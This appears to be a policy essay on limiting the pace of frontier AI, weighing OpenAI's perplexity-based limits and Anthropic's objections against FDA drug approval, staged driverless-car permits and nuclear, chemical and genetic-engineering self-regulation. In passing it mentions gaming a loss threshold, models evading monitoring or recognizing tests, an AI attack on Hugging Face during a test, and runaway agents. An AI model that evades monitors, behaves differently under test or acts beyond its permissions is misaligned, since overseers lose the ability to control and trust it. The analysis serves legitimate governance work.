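Researchers also call log-perplexity pretraining loss, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on a collection of OpenAI's internal source code, which is a perplexity of about 2.7 if the logarithm is natural.

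Pachocki argues that the other techniques in modern AI mostly use intelligence that comes from learning to predict. He suggests that laboratories adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30, proposing evolving limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. This would be an if-then commitment shared by the whole industry.

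According to Constantin, their post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that borrows the post's title, Downes (2026) calls the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI also published measurements that help its competitors. But in the race game, a limit with no checker or penalty does not change the payoffs.

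Perplexity does have an advantage over computing power, the measure used in the American and European laws, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold in the California and New York laws, and many took far fewer. California also counts later training of the same model, so some of them may still qualify, but a threshold meant to identify the most advanced models has become a poor way to do so. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that different kinds of training turn computing power into ability at different rates.

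### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

First, loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures, which use Anthropic's combined capability score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

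Second, a company could change its training so that the measured loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable. Kaplan thinks evading the limit this way would cost almost nothing.

Third, companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that companies could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, then jump ahead as soon as the limit rose.

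OpenAI's history supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. But pretraining has improved quickly since then, so perplexity may be a better guide in 2026 than it was in 2024.

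Kaplan would keep loss and add three measures: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki also mentioned other measurements, so the two companies disagree less than it might seem. Kaplan's list is harder to cheat but also harder to turn into a single threshold.

### What would make a limit checkable

A checkable limit needs a measurement that is comparable across companies. Perplexity is not yet comparable, because companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. An outside body could fix much of this by keeping one secret collection of text, running every model on it, and calculating the loss per character instead of per token. A company could still deliberately worsen its score, so the body would also have to test the finished model and examine how the company trained it.

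Whoever enforces a limit would also have to see internal models, because a limit that applied only at release would have missed all three of Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that embedded evaluators monitor how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures are closer to the causes of recursive self-improvement than test scores are.

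Secrecy is a serious obstacle. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster, which is a fair concern in a debate about slowing down. An evaluator could instead see the exact figures and publish only whether the company was within the limit, but the public would then have to trust the evaluator.

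Someone also has to decide how much error to tolerate in a test for racing. Suppose a company gains 1 by racing instead of slowing down, and the test catches 60% of companies that race but wrongly accuses 20% of those that don't. A penalty of 2 would then make racing only 0.8 worse relative to slowing down (40% of 2), so companies would still gain by racing. The penalty would have to exceed 2.5 to deter them. A company facing a fine that large would want the right to challenge the measurement before an independent judge, and a voluntary agreement among rivals cannot easily provide such a judge.

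## Permission that depends on evidence: medicines and driverless cars

Drug companies compete with one another too, but none may sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the company's evidence that it is safe and works. California gives permission for driverless cars in stages, each with its own requirements. Both systems have run long enough for outsiders to study their benefits and drawbacks.

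### From sulfanilamide to thalidomide

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and nobody had tested the mixture for toxicity. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No federal law required a safety test. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

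Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. A company now had to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But if the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could usually start selling it, so a drug could reach the market because an overworked reviewer had not acted in time.

In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the FDA, received an application from the William S. Merrell Company to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She found the safety data inadequate and declared the application incomplete. Merrell resubmitted it several times, and each time the 60-day review period began again. After reading a report of nerve damage in British patients, Kelsey also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Late in 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects.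 The drug harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide, but only 17 known cases were in the United States, some of them because Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors as a clinical trial.

Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first refused to approve thalidomide, and she never had to prove that the drug was dangerous. The law let her wait for better data, although it required her to keep finding reasons to withhold approval.

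The 1962 amendments ended automatic approval and gave the FDA more control over trials. They also required "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug works. Thalidomide was unsafe, and the 1938 law already covered safety, so the case for requiring evidence of effectiveness rested on other drugs. By 1984 the FDA had reviewed 3,443 products approved under the old law and found 1,051 ineffective.

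### Who bears the burden at each phase

| Stage | Typical number of people | Main question | If the FDA does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | None; laboratory and animal tests | Is it safe enough to try in people? | Trials may begin after 30 days |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | What dose can people tolerate? | The trial continues |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | The trial continues |
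| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | The trial continues |
| Application to sell | – | Is the evidence good enough for the stated use? | The company may not sell |
| After approval | Everyone who takes it | Are there rarer harms? | Sales continue |

The company has to produce evidence at every stage before approval, but it needs the FDA's explicit consent only when it applies to sell the drug. After approval, the FDA must make a case for withdrawing the drug.

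The company also runs the trials and pays for them. The FDA checks the data and can inspect the trial sites, but it rarely runs its own experiments. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, runs its own tests but cannot refuse permission.

The FDA estimates that about a third of drugs that enter Phase 2 go on to Phase 3, so many drugs that looked promising enough to give to patients fail proper testing. Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

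### The drugs that never arrived

Patients harmed by a bad drug may sue and appear on television, but those who die because a good drug is late, or because no company thought it worth developing, usually don't know that a drug might have helped them. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented think tank, puts the monetary cost of the approval process at more than $1.1 billion and warns that companies will develop fewer drugs as a result.

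In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to count the missing drugs. Using data from before the 1962 amendments, he related the number of new drugs each year to the size of the prescription market, then projected that relationship forward to predict about 41 new drugs a year. Only about 16 a year appeared. He found little sign that the missing ones would have been mostly useless. He estimated that, on balance, the amendments cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

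The estimate depends on the assumption that nothing else changed in 1962. New drug introductions had been falling since about 1959, and thalidomide would probably have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law. Peltzman also judged drugs largely by how well they sold, on the theory that doctors soon learn what works, but doctors often can't tell without controlled trials.

Britain is a rough comparison, because it did not require proof of effectiveness in the 1960s. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States over the decade, and about threefold in Britain. If the productivity of American drug research would otherwise have fallen as much as Britain's, regulation roughly halved it. That is still a large loss, but Peltzman had blamed the amendments for the whole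 decline. Neither study counts the people the FDA protected by deterring companies from trying to sell harmful or useless drugs.

### What happens when the reviewer has a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. It had to decide on 90% of applications within 12 months or face funding cuts, according to the Harvard Gazette (2008). In 1997 Congress shortened the standard deadline to 10 months and kept a six-month deadline for "priority" drugs. Critics said the fees made the FDA too dependent on the industry, as Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) recounts. Average review time did fall, from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

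In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) tested whether review deadlines made approved drugs less safe. They first examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once deadlines existed, approvals clustered just before them. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the rate fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992.

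They then compared the post-approval records of 337 drugs from the deadline era, adjusting for factors including the disease treated, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of receiving a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with other drugs. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that deadlines cut short the final discussions about labels and risks.

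*Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli, an economist at the FDA, disputes the link between approvals near a deadline and safety problems. It reports that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant after they corrected errors in the data and added plausible confounding variables. In an earlier version of the dispute, Carpenter corrected a previous study in 2008 after the FDA found mistakes. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports his new finding that 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result, which helps explain why it is so fragile.

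There is therefore much stronger evidence that deadlines changed the timing of the FDA's decisions than that they made those decisions worse. Even if deadlines did make decisions worse, Carpenter and colleagues allow that faster access to good drugs might outweigh the harm. Anyone who wants firm deadlines for AI regulators, as Kornbluh does, should at least expect a rush of decisions before each one.

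### Driverless cars by stages

A drug company waits years for one large decision, while California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three separate permits for driverless cars: one for testing with a safety driver, one for testing without one, and one for deployment. Robotaxi companies must still meet the separate requirements of the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

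The first permits date from 2014 and the first driverless ones from 2018. Before April 2026, a company did not have to drive any set distance before moving to the next phase. Under rules adopted that month, it must complete 50,000 test miles at each phase for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains. The company must also write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that its vehicles and operations are safe.

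Driving 50,000 miles is a fairly weak test of safety. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles. An equally dangerous driverless car would average 0.2 injury crashes in 50,000 miles. A car five times as dangerous would average one, but would still have none about 37% of the time. The early stages can identify a car that is plainly bad at driving, but most of the evidence about injuries has to come after the public is exposed.

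#### The suspension of Cruise

In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, expand its robotaxi service in San Francisco to all hours. The city had asked the commission to impose safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that within days Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders, and one had collided with a fire truck. It adds that the Department of Motor Vehicles could only suspend or revoke a permit, which seemed drastic, so the department got Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

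On October 2, 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then dragged her 20 feet underneath it as it pulled over. According to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023), Cruise showed officials video that ended at the first stop and did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned this from another government agency, received the full video on October 13 and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and General Motors closed the robotaxi business.

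The staged permits gave the DMV the power to stop Cruise, but the DMV depended on the company for the facts. It found out that Cruise had misdescribed the crash because the crash happened on a public street and another agency knew more about it. An AI developer that misdescribed an incident on its own servers might be harder to catch.

The 2026 rules fix two weaknesses that Cruise exposed. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, hours, roads or weather conditions without shutting it down. Companies must also report cars that get stuck in traffic, which the DMV used to learn about from social media and the news. Those with deployment permits must report crashes to the state as well.

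#### Waymo's record, and the freeway bar

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has by far the largest record. It analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in November. Waymo's researchers described the method in a 2025 paper in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, which covered 56.7 million miles. They counted the crashes that Waymo must report to federal regulators, regardless of fault, and divided them by miles driven. They compared this rate with one for human drivers in the same areas, based on police-reported crashes and adjusted for unreported ones.

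Outsiders have checked only part of this evidence. The journal's reviewers examined the 2025 paper, and federal regulators publish the crash reports, but Waymo designed the comparison and supplied the mileage data. The insurer Swiss Re helped produce a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. Claims are useful evidence because they come from a different source than crash reports, although Waymo employees helped write this study too. The reduction is so large that even considerable error in the adjustments probably wouldn't eliminate it.

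The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's total mileage is only now reaching that distance.

The 2025 paper also covered only surface streets, so it is a poor guide to freeways. On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways after three of them entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and another appeared to try to pass a police traffic break. Waymo noted that there were no injuries or collisions at the Highway 101 site (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV acted because similar incidents in May had led to restrictions and corrections that evidently did not work. It will keep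 the ban until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026).

The DMV's order is compatible with Waymo's good average, because cars can be safer than people overall and still be dangerous around construction workers. Under the old rules, the DMV would have had to choose between tolerating the problem and suspending the whole permit. Under the new ones, Waymo kept its city service and had to prove its cars safe again only where they had failed. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then also paused freeway rides in its other markets, where California's order did not apply.

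### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is trying staged permission on a smaller scale. Since October 5, 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

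If the physician found no serious error in the first 100 cases, the serious error rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the same calculation as for drug trials. After 500 cases with no serious error, it could still be as high as 0.6%. Error rates that high may be acceptable for acne creams but would be alarming for chemotherapy. The pilot is sensible mainly because the state limited the possible harm before it loosened the checks.

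### Licensing a general-purpose model

*Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering approval regulation of frontier AI, but says governments should first build the capacity to run it. Daniel Carpenter, who led the study of deadlines, is more doubtful about copying the FDA. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argue that a simple version of the FDA model would suit AI poorly, because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, and many parties share responsibility for a finished system.

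| | New medicine | Driverless car | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | A stated condition | Driving on permitted roads | Almost anything |
| Changes after approval | Fixed formula | Software updates | Updates, new tools and new safeguards |
| Who may be hurt | Mostly the patient | Passengers and other road users | Users and strangers anywhere |
| Test of success | Controlled trial | Crashes per mile against human drivers | No agreed test |

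Critics of licensing often start by objecting that no trial could cover everything people do with a chatbot, let alone an agent. But the FDA doesn't control every use of a drug either. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions it wasn't approved for, and a 2006 study found that they did so in about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs. This works tolerably well because a trained person decides for each patient. Most AI users have nobody in that role, so the comparison only partly answers the objection.

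Changes after release are easier to handle. Brundage and colleagues propose repeating a review after a major change or a serious incident, with automated monitoring in between. California already allows software changes to driverless cars while the state monitors their record. The FDA can approve an AI-enabled medical device together with a plan for its future updates, so the manufacturer doesn't have to reapply for each one. The agency had approved more than 800 AI-enabled devices by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe*, though most do narrow jobs such as reading scans.

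Delay is a more serious problem. GPT-5.6 reached its first customers in late June 2026. A ten-month review would have delayed it until the following April, by which time OpenAI would have had at least two stronger successors. A license could instead cover a small group of vetted customers at first, much as drug testing begins with a small trial, and expand as evidence arrives. That would shorten the delay only for some users, and it would give whoever chose the first customers a lot of power.

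A license required only for release would also not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. Drug law once had a similar gap, which let Merrell distribute thalidomide as an experiment. Congress closed it by regulating trials as well as sales. An AI law could likewise require a company to get permission before it runs highly capable agents internally with a route to the internet.

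Regulators can approve uses instead of models, as Utah and California do. An agency that knows medicine or roads can then set a test that resembles the actual job. Governor Newsom made a related point when he vetoed SB 1047 for ignoring whether models were used in risky settings. But approval by use does little about misuse or runaway agents, because nobody would seek approval for an act such as breaking into another company.

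The other is approval by capability level, which would turn if-then commitments into law. A regulator, not the developer, would define the tripwires, such as the ability to break into well-defended networks, and judge whether the safeguards worked. The law would apply to few models at a time and could cover internal use, but it would still depend on tests that a model may recognize as tests.

The two approaches cover different dangers, so a government could reasonably use both, but it would still have to define what counts as proof. When Congress demanded "well-controlled investigations" in 1962, medical researchers had been running randomized trials for more than a decade. AI evaluators have no comparable method for showing that a model will not turn against its developer, so a licensing law passed now would have to start with abilities that evaluators can measure, such as hacking.

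## Industries that policed themselves: nuclear power, chemicals and genetic engineering

When regulators lack a good test, they may have to rely on the people who know a technology best, most of whom work in the industry. Nuclear utilities, chemical companies and molecular biologists all wrote rules for themselves after a scare. Their results differ enough to suggest when self-regulation works.

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Genetic engineering |
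|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted the rules | The Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | The Bhopal disaster, 1984, and falling public trust | Biologists' worries about their own experiments, 1973–74 |
| Who checked compliance | Inspectors from an industry institute and other utilities | The companies themselves, with outside certification only after 2002 | Colleagues at first, then university committees and the main federal funder |
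| What violators faced | Pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums, a federal shutdown | Offers of help; no expulsions by 2000 | Disapproval at first, then loss of grants |
| Outcome | Large gains, hard to attribute | No measurable cut in pollution; fewer accidents in one study | No known illness from the research |

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. About 18 months earlier, a crew at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced essentially the same failure and worked out what to do. Nobody passed the lesson on to other plants, according to Jack Devanney, a critic of American nuclear regulation. A presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and in December 1979 the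 utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

INPO belongs to the companies it inspects. Utility chief executives sit on its board, and members' dues fund most of its roughly $110 million budget. Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States has been a member from the start.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. It found that INPO inspected every site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched operators handle simulated emergencies. For plants that perform well, INPO now alternates full reviews with visits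 by as few as four people, and it monitors each plant's data in between, according to NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, part of which INPO wrote. This saves effort but makes INPO more dependent on data that the plants supply.

INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives privately and shows them everyone's grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 must explain why on the spot, and a 5 means a shutdown. In 2011 about 40% of plants had a 1, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s. INPO keeps the grades from the public because it believes plant staff would otherwise be less frank. The peer pressure seems to work. A commenter on Devanney's essay recalled that staff would "bend over backwards" to please INPO but would fight the federal regulator when they thought they were right.

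The grades also affect what plants pay for insurance. The utilities' mutual insurer writes essentially all the property insurance for American nuclear plants, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). The insurer reviews INPO's evaluations and charges plants with better grades less. INPO can suspend a member that ignores it, which would make insurance hard for that member to get. INPO had never needed to suspend one, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

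The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant, which the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO held meetings, sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but the NRC had to order a shutdown in 1987. INPO then criticized the utility's management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. The case established INPO's reputation, but its pressure on the utility had failed for more than two years before the NRC acted. The NRC may have been slow partly because it trusted INPO. *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) recounts that the industry resisted federal inspection of its management, and that in the mid-1980s the NRC deferred to INPO instead.

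In the early 1980s a typical nuclear plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, most plants had no such shutdowns in a year, and workers' collective radiation dose had fallen by a factor of seven. Median output is now above 93%, although emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years.

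These are INPO's own figures, and nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Devanney, who thinks INPO far more effective than the NRC, attributes much of the rise in output during the 1980s to growing demand for electricity. INPO also missed damage at Davis-Besse, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

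The political scientist Joseph Rees gave the best-known explanation of INPO's success in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities, each of which could be ruined by an accident at another's plant. Rees found that before 1979 each had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterward they formed a community with shared standards and could embarrass members who fell short. But Rees did not think shame was enough, and he called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Devanney adds a financial reason. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the operator's own insurance covers, the other reactor owners have to contribute.

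Both supports may be weaker for the next generation of reactors. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive said that the institute had barely communicated with some new developers, many of them designing very small reactors. Other developers worry about sharing trade secrets. A commentary in RTO Insider (2025) argues that the Trump administration is undermining the NRC's authority. If that continues, it will test how well INPO works without a strong regulator behind it.

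### Chemicals and Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed the chemical industry favorably, down from 30% in 1980. In 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a program that had begun in Canada, and made it a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash, who studied industry codes of this kind, found that they arise only where the public thinks an industry is unsafe or can't be trusted.

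Responsible Care had ten principles and more than 100 recommended practices, but it set no limits on pollution and let companies choose their own targets. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in the office. Each company also graded its own progress, and the chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law made it risky for competitors to punish one another, and by 2000 the association had expelled nobody for breaking the rules.

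King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's self-regulation program worked without penalties. They took federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996 and weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is. They scored each plant by how much more or less it emitted than expected for its size and branch of the industry. They then averaged the scores for each company and compared how fast the program's members and non-members improved.

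The program attracted large, well-known companies and also relatively dirty ones. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference disappeared when King and Lenox compared each company's performance before and after it joined or left, but that test was weak because few companies joined or left after 1990. They were more confident that the program had not helped than that it had done harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look worse.

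Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the same period. The association could therefore point to a real improvement without having caused it. Lenox attributed the decline to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, reached a similar conclusion with a better method. It followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies choose whether to join the program, so members may differ from non-members in ways that also affect pollution. To account for this, the study used conditions at a company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join but should not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If plants like the one in Louisiana became cleaner when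 their owners joined for such reasons, the program was probably the cause.

Members' toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year, compared with 2.6% for non-members, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no benefit from membership once they compared similar plants. In several versions of their analysis, membership raised this pollution by 7 to 9%, which is more than the average plant cut in a year.

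The same two researchers got quite a different result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), which used a similar method and the same years, estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of nearly 70%. A likely reason is that an explosion hurts the company that causes it, while routine emissions mostly hurt the neighbors. If so, the program worked best where members already had a strong reason to follow it.

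In 2002 the association announced a new management system and outside verification, and it later required members to get independent certification. All three studies end before these changes could have made a difference. Some indirect evidence suggests that certification helps. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in 2005 that American plants that joined ISO 14001, an environmental standard with outside audits, reduced their emissions more than comparable plants that did not.

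### The pause on genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of work:

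- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have;
- joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the pause. In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide what should replace it. They agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Riskier work would require more tightly sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would remain off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into detailed rules for anyone receiving its funding.

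The organizers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. This made agreement easier, because participants could concentrate on laboratory safety, which they understood. But the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to the meeting, was then expanding a secret biological weapons program that later used genetic engineering. Few members of the public took part, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had made public policy in private.

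Scientists kept to the pause for several reasons, most of which did not require them to be unusually virtuous. It covered only certain experiments and lasted about seven months. Few laboratories could do the work, their scientists knew one another, and most depended on public grants. A lawyer at Asilomar also warned the scientists that they could be sued if their experiments hurt someone, which several participants remembered as a turning point.

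Compliance became harder when there was money to be made. Genentech, the first major genetic engineering company, opened in 1976. The following year, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing to copy the gene for insulin, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The public learned of it months later from the journal *Science*. In 1980 Martin Cline of UCLA tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and NIH withdrew some of his grants. NIH could not punish private companies this way, because its rules bound only institutions that took its money. Companies mostly followed the rules anyway. Congress was considering binding laws in 1977, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT.

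No known illness has resulted from this kind of research, but the rules may have had little to do with that, because the danger was probably smaller than biologists had feared. NIH had scientists test the risk, and in 1979 they reported that a mouse virus was far less infectious when its DNA was inside bacteria than on its own. NIH relaxed most of its rules over the next few years. Asilomar is therefore better evidence that scientists can agree to pause their research than that the pause prevented a disaster.

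### Testing the AI commitments

The first condition for success is that one member's accident hurts the others. AI companies meet it only in part. The attack on Hugging Face increased public support for rules that would bind all of them, but California sued only OpenAI, and Anthropic still sold shares to the public that November. No equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act makes AI developers pay for one another's accidents. Most utilities in 1979 had a regional monopoly and gained no customers when a distant reactor failed. AI companies compete far more directly, and one might gain customers when a rival's model fails.

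The second condition is real inspection. Anthropic comes closest to meeting it, since METR's staff can see almost as much as Anthropic's own risk team and can publish what they find. The other signatories of September's White House accord have promised external auditors, which Responsible Care lacked for its first decade. But the accord creates no body like INPO to apply one standard to all six companies, and the companies are unlikely to let rivals' engineers examine their models. Michael Bromwich, who regulated offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon spill, raised the same concern about copying INPO in the oil industry.

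It also matters who runs the inspections. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, because it thinks lobbying would undermine its credibility. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards while lobbying against regulation. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had sunk to a level almost every company could already meet. AI companies would run the same risk if they gave the job to their trade association.

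The accord is weakest on the third condition, a credible threat from outside. The government showed that it can hurt an AI company when it forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June. But that order wasn't a response to a broken industry standard, and OpenAI apparently faced no federal penalty after the attack on Hugging Face. A threat improves behavior only if companies can avoid it by behaving well. Nuclear utilities know roughly what will make the NRC intervene, and INPO can try several milder penalties first. AI companies face no comparable intermediate penalties, only embarrassment or an unpredictable government order.

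Self-regulation can also weaken the threat of outside regulation that it depends on. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, argue that voluntary rules reduce political support for binding ones. Freedman has a stake in the argument as the head of an organization that promotes government-licensed private verifiers, but coal ash is a historical example. American electric utilities once offered a voluntary plan for storing the ash, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water.

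Asilomar offers limited support for a voluntary slowdown in AI. Only a few companies can build frontier models, and their leaders know one another, much as the biologists did. But the biologists gave up a short list of experiments for a few months, before much money was at stake. AI companies would have to limit their main business indefinitely, and they don't depend on a public funder that could cut them off.

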